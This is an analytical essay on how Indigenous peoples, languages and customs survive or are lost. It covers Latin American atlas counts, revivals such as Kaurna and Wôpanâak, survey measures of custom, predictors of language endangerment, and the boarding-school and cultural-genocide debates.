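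The Spanish speakers include the Lenca of Honduras and El Salvador, the Muisca of Colombia, and the Huarpe and Diaguita of Argentina. Of the 55 peoples who speak only Portuguese, 38 live in Brazil's Northeast, where Portuguese settlement began early.

Some entries are doubtful. Albó and colleagues list the Totoró of Colombia and the Zápara of Ecuador among the peoples who speak only Spanish in daily life, but FILAC later counted both languages as living, with very few speakers. The Fulni-ô of Pernambuco speak Yathê, so Albó and colleagues are also wrong to state that no Indigenous language is still spoken in Brazil's Northeast.

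The count of 102 is too low in other ways. It leaves out peoples who shifted to another Indigenous language, such as the Uru of Lake Poopó in Bolivia, who now speak Quechua and Spanish. Farther north, at Irohito, the Uru speak Aymara, and only two people reported in the 2012 census that they could speak the local form of Uru. Most of the Garífuna on Nicaragua's coast have adopted an English-based creole.

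The Brazilian census is newer than the atlas but cannot replace it here. It counted 391 peoples and 295 languages, but this does not mean that 96 peoples have no language of their own. Several peoples may share one language, and in parts of the Amazon a single community uses several languages.

A defender of the language measure could reply, as with the Irish, that these peoples have kept an identity but no culture of their own. That may be true of some, but the defender has to show it from how those peoples live. Otherwise, the claim that a people ends with its language is true only by definition.

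The number of people who identify with a group can also change very quickly. Guatemala's Xinca language has almost no speakers left, yet the recorded Xinca population rose from 16,214 in 2002 to 264,167 in the next census, about 16 years later. Births alone cannot explain an increase that large. Either most of these people had always thought of themselves as Xinca and had not said so, or they had come to think so recently, and the census does not show which. In Bolivia, the proportion of people who identified as Indigenous fell from 66 to 41.5 per cent between 2001 and 2012, without any disaster that could account for it.

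The 102 peoples show that a people can outlast its language, but not how often peoples do. The atlas leaves out peoples who lost their language and then stopped existing as a group, because no group is left to count. A very rough estimate is possible for Brazil. If it had 1,200 languages in 1500 and has about 180 now, it has lost about 1,000. Only 55 peoples there are on record as having outlasted their language, or roughly one for every 18 languages lost. The real proportion could be quite different, since several peoples may have spoken one language and survivors often joined other groups. Still, the estimate suggests that in Brazil a people usually disappeared along with its language. Epidemics, slavery and war could have destroyed both at once, so this would not mean that losing the language destroyed the people.

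### Guaraní in Paraguay

Paraguay is the reverse case, because an Indigenous language thrives there mostly among people who do not consider themselves Indigenous. FILAC reports that more than 77 per cent of Paraguayans are bilingual in Spanish and a form of Guaraní, the highest level of bilingualism in the region. In 2012 only 1.8 per cent of the population was Indigenous. In colonial times, missionaries helped to spread Guaraní by preaching in it, as a "general language", to many groups, and the children of Spanish settlers and Guaraní women grew up speaking it.

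Paraguayan Guaraní is safe on any scale of language vitality. It is an official language, and millions of people use it at home. It is less clear which people's survival this shows, because most of the speakers are Paraguayans who share the language, and often some ancestry, with the Guaraní of 1500 but belong to a different society. Indigenous peoples such as the Mbya speak their own varieties of Guaraní, and the success of the national language is not evidence that Mbya parents are passing theirs on.

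Albó and colleagues left the non-Indigenous speakers out of their atlas because its subject was Indigenous peoples. FILAC's figure for Paraguay also counts only Indigenous speakers, who make up 0.9 per cent of the population. The proportion of Paraguayans who speak an Indigenous language is therefore about 1 per cent if only Indigenous speakers are counted, and more than 77 per cent if all speakers are.

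Paraguay is an extreme example but not the only one. In Argentina, people who do not identify as Indigenous speak Guaraní in Corrientes province and Quechua in Santiago del Estero. Around Cuzco in Peru, according to Albó and colleagues, people commonly use the word "Indigenous" only for those who live on the high grasslands, and many other Quechua speakers call themselves mestizo, or mixed. Some of them may avoid the word because of the contempt long attached to it, so their answers do not always show how they see themselves.

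Guaraní is also replacing other Indigenous languages. In the Chaco, the dry plain that covers western Paraguay, Albó and colleagues found several peoples gradually giving up their own languages for the Paraguayan form of Guaraní. A combined total of speakers would hide this loss, as with Kriol in Australia, so each people needs a separate count.

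## Adding what a count of speakers misses: revived languages and living customs

In the 2016 Australian census, 44 Indigenous people reported speaking Kaurna, the language of the Adelaide Plains. According to the Office for the Arts, nobody had spoken it for nearly 60 years when people began to rebuild it from historical sources. Those 44 people are hard to classify in a count of fluent speakers. Such a count also leaves out ceremonies, kinship rules and ties to land, which a people can keep while speaking English or Spanish.

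### Rebuilding a language from documents

Some communities begin reviving their language while a few elderly speakers remain. Around Broome in Western Australia, adults learned Yawuru from the handful of older fluent speakers, and the community now teaches it to children. Where no speakers are left, people have to work from documents and recordings. The Office for the Arts describes five steps, which overlap in practice.

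1. Set up a team and gather the sources. The community first decides whether it is ready, since the work can bring back painful memories, and who has authority over it. Members then search the archives. At a two-week workshop in 2019, a Ngunnawal woman and her colleagues found a couple of hundred words, including some that her grandparents had used.
2. Work out how the words sounded and agree on a spelling. Many of the people who wrote them down knew little of the language, so the team has to ask what each writer heard that led to that spelling.
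3. Work out the grammar. Related languages can suggest patterns that the sources show only in part.
4. Decide what to do about gaps. Someone has to coin words for modern things or borrow them from neighbouring languages. The community also decides whether outsiders may learn the language.
5. Produce dictionaries, courses and recordings, and help people use them.

Myaamia is the language of the Miami, many of whom the US government moved from Indiana to Kansas and later to Oklahoma. Its last fluent speakers had died by the early 1960s. Dictionaries that French Jesuit missionaries wrote around 1700 were among the best sources on the language. The missionaries seldom marked whether a vowel was long or short, so the linguist David Costa recovered many of the lengths by comparing their entries with later records and with related languages.

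In the 1990s Daryl Baldwin, a Miami citizen, learned the language from Costa's work and other documents, and he and his wife used it at home with their children. The tribe and Miami University in Ohio have run a joint language project since 2001. Tribal members use Myaamia for greetings, prayers, personal names and games, and teach it at summer programmes. Probably several hundred people know some of it, but far fewer could hold a long conversation.

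Wôpanâak, the language of the Wampanoag of south-eastern Massachusetts, stopped being spoken in the nineteenth century. Its written records are unusually rich because the missionary John Eliot published a complete Bible in a closely related form of the language in 1663, and Native people wrote their own letters, wills and deeds. The Bible is very useful for working out the grammar, because researchers can compare each verse with the English and see which endings recur where the English has "we" or "they".

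Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag woman, began the revival of Wôpanâak in 1993 and studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to carry it out. Her daughter, born in 2004, became the first native speaker in more than a century. According to widely quoted figures, 5 children were native speakers in 2014, 15 adults were proficient and about 500 people were learning the language. The total is 20 speakers if learners are excluded and more than 500 if they are included.

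The main source for reviving Kaurna is a grammar and word list that two German missionaries, Christian Teichelmann and Clamor Schürmann, published in 1840. It contained few number words, so the revivers made new ones from the birth-order names that Kaurna families gave their children. *Mila*, "five", comes from Milaitya, a name for a fifth-born child. People use Kaurna mostly in speeches of welcome, songs and names, though some speak it in daily life. Sixteen of the 44 speakers in the census were under 15.

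Schürmann also compiled a dictionary of Barngarla, a language from the Eyre Peninsula farther west. The last native speaker of Barngarla died in 1960, and in 2011 the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann offered to help Barngarla people revive it. *Language Breathes Life* (Sivak et al., 2019) reports interviews with 16 Barngarla people about the effects of the revival. They described closer ties to their ancestors, families and land, and more pride in who they were. Zuckermann co-wrote the study and it had no comparison group, so the interviews are better evidence of what the language means to these people than of its effect on their health.

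Reviving a language is easier when someone has recorded a fluent speaker. According to SBS's *Gumbaynggirr ngaawa yidaa barrwayay* (2026), a student, Diana Eades, went to Nambucca Heads in New South Wales in 1974 to record Harry Buchanan, one of the last fluent speakers of Gumbaynggirr. Ten years later, a group of elders asked a local clergyman, Stephen Morelli, to help save the language, so he took up linguistics. Their work led to a cooperative that produced the first Gumbaynggirr dictionary, and children now learn the language at a bilingual school.

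### The 113 languages under revival in Australia

In 2025–26 Australian communities were reviving at least 113 languages, nearly two-thirds of the 177 in use. According to Brennan, the work consists of language classes, lessons on ancestral land, recordings of elders and new teaching materials. These activities differ greatly in how much speech they produce, and a language can count as being revived long before anyone can converse in it.

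The third survey, in 2018–19, had found only 31 such languages. It seems doubtful that the two numbers are comparable, although the Productivity Commission thinks they may be. In the third survey, respondents chose the one description that best fitted their language. If grandparents still spoke it and children were attending classes, a respondent could reasonably have chosen "severely endangered" over "reviving". Respondents put 57 languages in the severely or critically endangered categories. Many of these could count as under revival by the Commission's definition, which includes any language that people are working to strengthen after a break in transmission.

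Census figures on children do not show which revivals are succeeding either, because the census does not separate a child who speaks a language all day from one who is learning it at school. In 2016 the ten largest languages under revival had 1,652 self-reported speakers between them, 30 per cent of whom were under 15. Among speakers of all Indigenous languages in 2021, the share under 15 was 28 per cent, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages spoken* (2025). By this measure, the revived languages look as healthy as languages that children have always learned at home.

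### Whether it is still the same language

Hebrew is the most successful language revival, and the Office for the Arts cites it to counter the belief that a lost language cannot return. Jews stopped using Hebrew in everyday speech more than 1,500 years ago but continued to pray, study and write in it. After 1880, settlers in Palestine began speaking it to their children, and about nine million people speak it today.

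In *Revivalistics* (2020) and earlier work, Zuckermann argues that modern Hebrew, which he calls "Israeli", is a hybrid rather than the language of the Bible. Most of the revivers had grown up speaking Yiddish or another European language. They learned Hebrew words and verb forms from books but kept much of their old pronunciation, sentence structure and phrasing, and their children learned this mixture as a mother tongue. For example, the everyday greeting *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", uses Hebrew words to reproduce a Yiddish phrase. Zuckermann adds that a feature was more likely to last if several of the revivers' languages shared it.

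Most scholars of Hebrew still regard it as one language with a long history, since its basic vocabulary and much of its grammar are ancient. English took in a huge number of French words after the Norman Conquest and is still considered the same language. Zuckermann can reply that English-speaking parents never stopped raising English-speaking children, whereas nobody had grown up speaking Hebrew for many centuries before its revival. The disagreement is partly about what makes a language the same one over time. Modern Hebrew is not the same language as ancient Hebrew if that requires an unbroken line of native speakers, but it fairly clearly is if resemblance and the speakers' own view are enough.

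Kaurna and Myaamia would also be hybrids by Zuckermann's account, probably to a greater degree. Nearly all their learners grew up with English and have a few dictionaries to work from, while the Hebrew revivers had a vast literature. The settlers in Palestine also needed a common language because they came from many countries, whereas Kaurna people already share English. Hebrew shows that revival is possible, but these advantages make it a poor guide to how often revival will succeed. Zuckermann does not regard a hybrid as a failure, and he has spent years helping to create one on the Eyre Peninsula.

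Wesley Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, points out in his 2008 essay *When Is an "Extinct Language" Not Extinct?* that reference works called Miami extinct while families were speaking it at home. He prefers "sleeping" for a language that has no speakers now but has good records and a community that claims it. "Extinct" implies that the loss is permanent. Leonard argues that the word also supports the idea that the Miami themselves belong to the past, and makes what they speak today seem inauthentic because it differs from what their ancestors spoke.

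He is right that "extinct" was a bad prediction. But Miami had no fluent speakers for about three decades, and anyone counting speakers has to record that somehow. Change alone does not disqualify a revived language, because languages that have been spoken continuously also change. In the third Australian survey, respondents reported that older people spoke Manyjilyjarra, which was declining, while younger people spoke Martu Wangka, which was gaining speakers. The two may be varieties of one language.

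A survival count can treat a revived language in three ways. The table applies each to the third Australian survey, excluding the two new languages and using the baseline of 250.

| Revived languages count as | Result for 2018–19 | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 121 languages in use (48%) | The break in transmission does not matter |
| Interrupted | 90 in continuous use (36%) and 31 revived (12%) | The break and the return both matter |
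| New | 90 in use (36%) | The old language was lost, and its successor belongs with Kriol |

Classing revived languages as "interrupted" is the best default because readers can work out the other two results from it. Counting them as survivors would hide what colonisation did, and would let a country raise its survival rate by funding evening classes. Counting them as new has some support in Zuckermann's argument, but it treats the 1840 word list as irrelevant to what Kaurna children learn. It fits best where revivers drew on several lost languages, as Aboriginal Tasmanians did for palawa kani. The choice does not change the count of strong traditional languages (12, or about 5 per cent of the baseline), because no revived language had reached that level.

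An interrupted language could reasonably move to the first category once parents who grew up speaking it have raised children in it. Hebrew reached that point generations ago. Wôpanâak has had native speakers only since 2004, so it is too early to say whether it will.

### How surveys measure custom

The Australian government has asked Indigenous people about their customs for many years. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Survey* (2016), the guide to the 2014–15 survey, lists the questions. Interviewers asked whether people identified with a clan, tribal or language group, and whether they recognised an area as their homelands or traditional country. They also asked whether people had taken part in ceremonies, funerals, festivals and other events in the past year, and about activities such as hunting, gathering wild plants and telling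 traditional stories.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Performance Framework's *1.13 Community functioning* gives the main results for people aged 15 and over.

| Tie or practice in 2014–15 | Share of Indigenous Australians |
|---|---|
| Recognise homelands | 74% |
| Attended an Indigenous cultural event in the past year | 63% |
| Identify with a clan or language group | 62% |
| Speak an Indigenous language | 18% |

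Ties to land have also lasted better than language use. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Sense of belonging* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of Indigenous adults recognised homelands in 2002 and 76 per cent in 2022–23. Over roughly the same period, the share of Indigenous people using an Indigenous language at home fell from 12.1 to 9.5 per cent.

People who have newly identified as Indigenous help to explain the fall in language use. If most of them didn't know where their families came from, the figure for homelands should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. Perhaps many of them do know, or perhaps more of the people who already identified as Indigenous have found out.

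These questions set a much lower standard than speaking a language does. A person can recognise homelands without having been there. The list of events included sports carnivals and NAIDOC Week, an annual celebration of Indigenous culture, so an afternoon at a football carnival could count the same as a month of initiation ceremonies. People could also say they identified with a mission, a settlement that outsiders had set up to house and convert Indigenous people. That tie may be strong, but it did not exist in 1788.

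The figures for children are less encouraging. In 2014–15, 54 per cent of Indigenous children aged 2 to 14 had learned about Indigenous culture at school, but only 17 per cent had learned about their own clan or language group. General lessons may strengthen a shared Indigenous identity, but they do little to pass on any particular people's customs. However, 44 per cent of those aged 4 to 14 had spent time with an Indigenous leader or elder in the previous week, and some presumably learned more that way.

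Another survey, the Mayi Kuwayu study, began by asking Indigenous people what should count as culture. Bourke, Chapman and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultural indicators*, describe how an Indigenous-led team held 28 focus groups with 197 people between 2015 and 2017. The questionnaire covers six areas:

- connection to Country, meaning ancestral land and waters
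- beliefs and knowledge
- language
- family, kinship and community
- cultural expression and continuity
- self-determination and leadership

The focus groups changed the wording of many questions. A draft had asked for people's skin names, which are inherited kinship categories that can govern whom a person may marry. Some participants said it was not always proper to reveal them, so the final question is whether people know their skin names. The new question is more respectful, and more people will probably answer it, but the answers do not show whether they follow the marriage rules. The team also kept secret matters, such as men's or women's ceremonies, out of its notes and recordings. Such a survey will miss some of the most closely guarded customs, which may be among the most important.

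Mayi Kuwayu is a poor source for national percentages. The *Study protocol* projected 16,000 to 40,000 participants from 200,000 questionnaires. By 2022 the study had a little over 11,000, and people who care a lot about their culture may have been more likely to reply. Its strength is that it follows the same people, with new questionnaires about every three years. Unlike a single survey, it can show whether someone who stops speaking a language later gives up other customs.

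### Why customs are harder to count

Customs are harder to count than languages. Linguists argue about where one language ends and another begins, but they can at least test for mutual intelligibility, and there is no similar test for customs. A songline, for example, is the route of ancestral beings across the land, preserved in songs, stories, dances and sacred places. The Seven Sisters songline, the subject of a 2017 exhibition at the National Museum of Australia, crosses three deserts and the country of six language groups. It could count as one custom, as six if each language group's part is counted separately, or as several hundred if each song and site is.

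There is no baseline either. Early colonists wrote down word lists, but nobody surveyed how many people attended ceremonies in 1788 or knew the law for a particular place. The official figures on homelands go back only to the 1990s. Even recent surveys are hard to compare because the questions change. In 2008 interviewers asked people how important attending cultural events was to them, but in 2014–15 they did not.

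Customs also change gradually, and seldom have an equivalent of a language's last speaker. A family's funerals may once have taken weeks, with songs in the old language. They now take two days and are held in a church, in English, but relatives still travel hundreds of kilometres and avoid saying the dead person's name. An interviewer would record attendance at a funeral in both cases. Someone has to decide how much of the older ceremony must remain for the custom to count as surviving, and relatives may disagree. Patten avoids this problem by basing continuity on who brings up the children, but that does not settle whether a particular ceremony has lasted.

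Some parts of custom can be measured in better units. The Australian government has a target for the area of land and sea over which Indigenous people hold legal rights, and the Productivity Commission judges in its *Closing the Gap Annual Data Compilation Report* (2026) that the target is on track. Legal rights make it easier for people to care for land, but the area covered does not measure how often anyone burns the undergrowth, cleans a waterhole or takes children to a sacred site. Customary law is even harder to measure. The 2014–15 questions on language and culture did not cover who settles disputes or whether families follow the rules on marriage.

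The economist Nicholas Biddle found that no single index could summarise the variation in the 2014–15 data on what the government calls community functioning, which covers ties to culture and land along with resilience and safety. It is better to publish separate figures for land, ceremony, kinship, belief and language than to combine them into one score, even if they give conflicting results.

### Whether customs disappear with the language

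Many people keep some customary ties without speaking an Indigenous language, so a count of speakers alone misses them. In 2014–15, 74 per cent recognised homelands, but only 18 per cent spoke an Indigenous language. Even if every speaker recognised homelands, at least three-quarters of the people who recognised them did not speak an Indigenous language. By the same reasoning, at least 70 per cent of those who identified with a clan or language group did not speak one.

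Creative Australia's *Living Culture* reports that people who speak or understand an Indigenous language are much more likely to attend Indigenous festivals and take part in Indigenous arts. But the same is true of people who recognise homelands, so language may be only one sign of a closer connection to Indigenous culture.

Remoteness does not seem to explain the link. According to Biddle and Crawford, earlier research found that people in remote areas were slightly less likely to take part in Indigenous cultural production, after allowing for other differences between people. It also found that knowing or studying an Indigenous language was more common among highly educated people. A person who regains a language at university may also become more active in other parts of the culture, so language and cultural participation may influence each other.

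The best-known evidence that customs depend on particular languages comes from research on medicinal plants. In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte collected records of plant remedies from 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. They counted 12,495 "medicinal plant services", each pairing a plant with a type of ailment that people treat with it. More than 75 per cent were recorded for only one language. Most of the languages were threatened, unlike most of the plants.

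The word "triggers" in the title is stronger than these data support. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte did not follow any community as it changed its language, so they could not observe whether remedies were forgotten. Some remedies may also look unique because a botanist interviewed one people thoroughly and never visited its neighbours. Still, the study found little of the recorded knowledge in more than one language. If a community stopped using its remedies when it changed its language, most of them would survive only in the botanists' notes.

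Stanford Zent (2001) came closer to observing such a loss among the Piaroa of Venezuela. He found that people with more schooling and better Spanish tended to know less about local plants. Yet the Piaroa still spoke their own language, so losing it cannot have been the cause. Children who spend their days in a classroom have less time to learn about plants in the forest, whatever language they speak. School may weaken both the language and the knowledge, in which case the loss of one would predict the loss of the other without causing it.

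Some customs have lasted for centuries without the everyday language that once went with them. While Hebrew had no native speakers, Jews kept the Sabbath, the dietary laws and the rules on marriage, and discussed them in Aramaic, Arabic, Yiddish and other languages. Hebrew remained the language of prayer, and each generation could consult a large body of written law. An unwritten ceremony lacks these protections. If its meaning lies mainly in the words of a song, losing the language is likely to harm it more than it would a dance or a rule about whom to marry.

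In north-eastern Brazil, many of the peoples who now speak only Portuguese perform the *toré*, a ritual of dance and song. In the first half of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials treated the *toré* as a sign that a community was truly Indigenous and deserved protection. Some communities that no longer performed it learned it from neighbours who did. For them the *toré* is more like a revived language than a custom that outlived their language, so a count of customs needs an "interrupted" category too.

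## Finding out why a language was lost and whether the loss was forced

Two peoples might each have only a dozen elderly speakers of their language left. In one case, officials took the children away to schools where teachers beat them for using their parents' language. In the other, young families moved to a city and chose to raise their children in the language they heard there. Both languages get the same grade on a vitality scale, though only the first loss was forced. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence about causes, which surveys of speakers rarely collect.

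### What goes with language loss worldwide

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, looked for causes of language endangerment that operate worldwide. They also forecast that about 1,500 languages could stop being spoken by 2100, but most of the article concerns the present. They studied 6,511 languages, over 90 per cent of the world's spoken languages, and tested 51 possible predictors of how endangered each one is. The predictors include the number of speakers, the number of neighbouring languages, roads, schooling, income, climate, farmland and laws on minority languages. They measured endangerment by each language's grade on the EGIDS scale, merging levels 1 to 6a into a single "stable" level.

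Such a study is difficult because neighbouring and related languages are not independent evidence. Two languages in the same valley share a government, a climate and a road, and two related languages often share a history. Counting each one separately would overstate the evidence. Bromham and colleagues dealt with this in four steps.

1. They recorded how closely each pair of languages is related, how far apart the two are, and whether their territories meet or nearly meet.
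2. They let the model predict a language's level of endangerment partly from the levels of its relatives and neighbours. A predictor such as road density then gets credit only for what those links leave unexplained.
3. They gave each of 12 regions its own average level and allowed every predictor to have a different effect in each region.
4. They chose the predictors using a random two-thirds of the languages and checked them on the remaining third.

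Without this correction, poverty can appear to endanger languages, because the tropics have many small languages and many poor countries. A follow-up article, *Language endangerment*, reports no evidence of a link between national income and endangerment after allowing for location, relatedness and the other variables.

Five factors predicted language endangerment both worldwide and regionally. A language is more likely to be endangered if it has few first-language speakers, if many nearby languages are endangered, if the surrounding area has many roads, and if people in its country spend more years at school. It is less likely to be endangered if it borders many other languages. The number of speakers was the strongest predictor, but it explains less than it seems to, since any language that children stop learning will eventually have few speakers.

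The result for neighbouring languages contradicts a common assumption that contact between languages kills the smaller ones. If it did, languages on islands or behind mountains should be safer, but Bromham and colleagues found no sign of that either. Their explanation is that people who regularly deal with several neighbouring peoples often learn the neighbours' languages and keep their own. However, the analysis counted only other local languages as neighbours. It included English, Spanish and seven other world languages only as official languages of countries, so the result does not mean that contact with English-speaking settlers was harmless.

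The link between roads and language endangerment is harder to interpret, since neither income nor the growth of towns accounts for it. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads connect remote communities to places where trade and government use a dominant language, so villagers leave for work and outsiders move in. In Papua New Guinea, linguists have credited the lack of roads with slowing the spread of Tok Pisin, the country's main common language.

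Schooling predicted endangerment much better than income or life expectancy did, so it isn't simply a sign of economic development. Laws that provide for teaching in minority languages made no consistent difference, perhaps partly because they vary so much in purpose and practice. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, mainly used children's home languages as a bridge to English.

The schooling result is weak in one respect because it relies on present-day national averages. Every language in Australia gets the same number, including languages that lost their last speakers before most Aboriginal children had seen a classroom. Today's schools cannot have caused those losses. Separate averages for each region remove part of the problem. An earlier study in one remote community in northern Australia also found the same pattern among individuals, where people with more schooling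 used fewer elements of their Indigenous language. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The best model explained 34 per cent of the variation in endangerment. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that it could not include massacres, punishment for speaking a language or the removal of children, because no consistent worldwide data exist for them. It also counts a year in a school that taught in the children's language the same as a year in a school where children were beaten for speaking it. The study is good evidence that schools matter, but it cannot show whether a particular people lost its language by force.

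### Why settlers made such a difference

Gary Simons and Paul Lewis found in 2013 that more than 75 per cent of the languages in use in Australia, Canada and the United States in 1950 were extinct or moribund, compared with under 10 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Seifart et al. (2018) cite Harmon and Loh's index as evidence of the same pattern. Simons and Lewis's figures exclude languages that the settler countries lost before 1950, so the full gap is wider.

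European powers colonised nearly all of Africa too, so colonisation in general cannot explain the difference. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene had already proposed an explanation in *Colonization, Globalization, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-First Century* (2002), which distinguishes three kinds of colony.

- In trade colonies, such as those on the West African coast from the fifteenth century, Europeans dealt with local people only now and then. Simplified trading languages grew up alongside the existing ones, and Mufwene knows of no significant language loss that resulted directly from this kind of colony.
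- In exploitation colonies, which covered most of Africa from the late nineteenth century, a small number of officials and company employees came for limited terms to extract raw materials. They taught their language to a local elite of clerks and administrators. Nearly everyone else went on working in African languages.
- In settlement colonies, such as Australia and most of North America, Europeans came to stay and became the majority. They built an economy that ran entirely in their own language, and they changed the land so much that Indigenous people could no longer live from it as before. People who needed wages then needed English.

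According to Mufwene, African languages that are losing speakers lose them mostly to other African languages, such as Swahili, Hausa, Wolof and Lingala, which people need in the growing cities. Bromham and colleagues found a similar pattern in the countryside, where language endangerment in Africa is associated with pasture and cropland. Hunter-gatherers who take up herding or farming may also take up the language of the herders or farmers. Mufwene's example from Asia is Taiwan, where the older Formosan languages have given way to Chinese, the language of work, and few people speak English.

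He also doesn't think power or prestige is enough to make a language spread. The Normans conquered England, but their descendants ended up speaking English.

South Africa was a settlement colony in which settlers never became the majority. The Khoi in the west lost their land early and worked on settlers' farms, where people spoke Afrikaans. In the east, most isiXhosa speakers still lived among other isiXhosa speakers after the conquest. The Khoi languages fared as Mufwene's account would predict for a settlement colony, and isiXhosa fared as it would predict for an exploitation colony, although both peoples lived under the same colonial government.

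It is hard to separate economic pressure from force in his account, because the two usually came together. The countries where settlers took over the economy, Australia, Canada and the United States, are also where governments removed Indigenous children on a large scale. Comparing these countries with Africa therefore cannot show how much of the language loss was due to economic pressure and how much to force, which requires looking at what happened to the children.

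### How removal and boarding schools broke transmission

Davis (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the arguments in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*. He considers language loss morally clearest when a powerful group bans a weaker group's language and brutally punishes people for using it. His examples include the suppression of Native American languages in the United States and of Kurdish in Turkey. Boarding schools for Indigenous children were the most systematic version of this policy in North America.

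Such a school interrupted the transmission of language at several points. It took children away at about the age of six, often for ten months of the year, so they heard little of their parents' language while still learning it. It mixed children from different peoples, who then had only English or French in common. Staff in many schools punished pupils for speaking anything else. When the children went home, some could no longer talk properly to their grandparents. Many former pupils later raised their own children in English to spare them the same treatment.

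Three official inquiries have tried to establish how many children went through this.

Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which heard from more than 6,000 witnesses, reported in 2015 that at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children had attended residential schools. The government funded the schools and churches ran most of them, from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The commission counted about 3,200 deaths, and archivists have since found records of more than 4,000. Some missionaries learned Cree or another local language and preached in it, but the general policy was to replace the children's languages.

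In 2024, the US Department of the Interior completed an investigation that identified 417 federal boarding schools operating between 1819 and 1969 and confirmed that at least 973 children died at them. Its researchers could name 18,624 pupils, but the records are so incomplete that the total number of pupils must be far higher.

*Bringing Them Home*, a 1997 report by Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, concluded that governments had forcibly taken between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families between about 1910 and 1970. In a 1994 national survey, about 10 per cent of Indigenous people aged 25 and over said they had been taken away as children, which suggests that the lower figure is nearer the truth for the country as a whole. But the survey could not include people who had died or who did not know they were Indigenous, and removal was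 much more common in some places than in others. Removal was often more final than in North America, because officials placed many children in institutions or white families with no intention of sending them back.

Removing one child in ten can threaten a language, because children who lose it may later marry speakers, and those couples may not pass it on. Suppose that everyone in a community speaks its language, that people marry within the community at random, and that couples use the language with their children only if both partners speak it. If officials remove a tenth of the children and those children lose the language, 90 per cent of the next generation speak it, and both partners speak it in 81 per cent of couples (0.9 × 0.9). If officials then remove a tenth of the next set of children, only 73 per cent grow up as speakers, and both partners speak the language in 53 per cent of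 couples. If officials instead remove one child in three each time, both partners speak it in 44 per cent of couples after one generation and 9 per cent after two.

Real families are less rigid than this, since some parents pass on a language on their own and some removed children relearn it when they return. Still, the calculation shows that a policy can break transmission without reaching most children, and that how long it lasts matters as much as how many children it takes. This may help explain differences within Canada. The number of Atikamekw speakers more than doubles in the projection for 2101. Atikamekw children were also sent to residential schools, but mainly from the 1950s onwards. In much of British Columbia, where many languages now have few speakers, the schools had been running since the nineteenth century. Atikamekw communities are also more remote, so how long the schools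 operated is only one possible explanation.

### Cultural genocide and the law

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who introduced the word "genocide" in his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, would have included much of this in its meaning. He meant a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, of which mass killing was only one method. He described eight fields in which the Germans were attacking the peoples they had conquered, including politics, religion, the economy and culture. One of his examples was Luxembourg, where the occupiers made German the only language of instruction. He saw genocide as having two phases, in which the oppressor first destroyed the group's way of life and then imposed its own.

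In 1947, the United Nations asked Lemkin and two other experts to advise on a draft treaty. The draft had a section on cultural genocide, meaning the deliberate destruction of a group's culture, whether or not anyone kills its members. It covered the forcible transfer of children to another group, bans on using a national language even in private, and the systematic destruction of books and monuments. The other two experts, Henri Donnedieu de Vabres and Vespasian Pella, thought this stretched the idea of genocide too far. Lemkin answered that a group cannot continue to exist without its "spirit and moral unity". He wanted to outlaw only drastic measures meant to make a group's culture disappear quickly and completely, not every policy of assimilation.

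In October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention. The United States, Canada, Brazil, Sweden, South Africa, New Zealand and several western European countries wanted it removed. The Soviet bloc, China, Pakistan and several Arab states were among those that wanted to keep it.

Some of the objections had little to do with self-interest. The Danish delegate said that putting gas chambers and the closing of libraries in one treaty showed no sense of proportion. Others thought that minority languages belonged in human rights law, or feared that a vague clause would stop governments from ratifying. But several delegates were plainly thinking of their own countries. The Swedish delegate asked whether Sweden's conversion of the Sami to Christianity might expose it to a charge of cultural genocide.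 The Brazilian delegate worried that minorities could use the clause to resist normal assimilation in new countries, and the South African delegate saw dangers in it where "primitive or backward groups" were concerned. Pakistan's delegate, Shaista Ikramullah, replied that cultural and physical genocide were complementary crimes, since people attack a group's culture for the same reason they kill its members.

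The committee restored only one item from the cultural section, the forcible transfer of children. It approved Greece's proposal to do so by 20 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Article II(e) of the Genocide Convention therefore lists "forcibly transferring children of the group to another group" as an act of genocide. Like the other listed acts, it counts as genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

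It remained unclear what kind of destruction perpetrators of genocide had to intend. People running a school can keep every pupil alive and still intend that none of them grows up Cree. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this question in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces took part in killing more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Its trial judges held in 2001 that genocide requires an intention to destroy a group physically or biologically, so an attack on only the cultural or social features that give a group its identity does not qualify. However, judges may treat the destruction of mosques and houses as evidence that the attackers also meant to destroy the people physically.

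The appeal judges upheld this reading in 2004, while reducing Krstić's own conviction to aiding and abetting genocide. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, disagreed about intention, arguing that the listed acts must usually be physical or biological but that the treaty does not require the intended destruction to be. His reading fits the clause on children better. Moving a child to another group does not kill anyone, and it is hard to see why the drafters restored the clause if they were concerned only with physical or biological destruction. The usual answer is that the transfer is a form of biological destruction, because a group deprived of its children cannot reproduce itself. That argument is convincing for permanent removal but less so for a boarding school that sends its pupils home at eighteen.

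Official bodies have reached different conclusions about child removal as a result. *Bringing Them Home*, published before the Krstić judgment, called the Australian removals genocide under the Convention because one of their main aims was to end Indigenous cultures. In the same year, Australia's High Court rejected a genocide claim over removals in the Northern Territory. The court found that the law behind the removals did not authorise acts intended to destroy a group, since it required officials to act in the children's interests.

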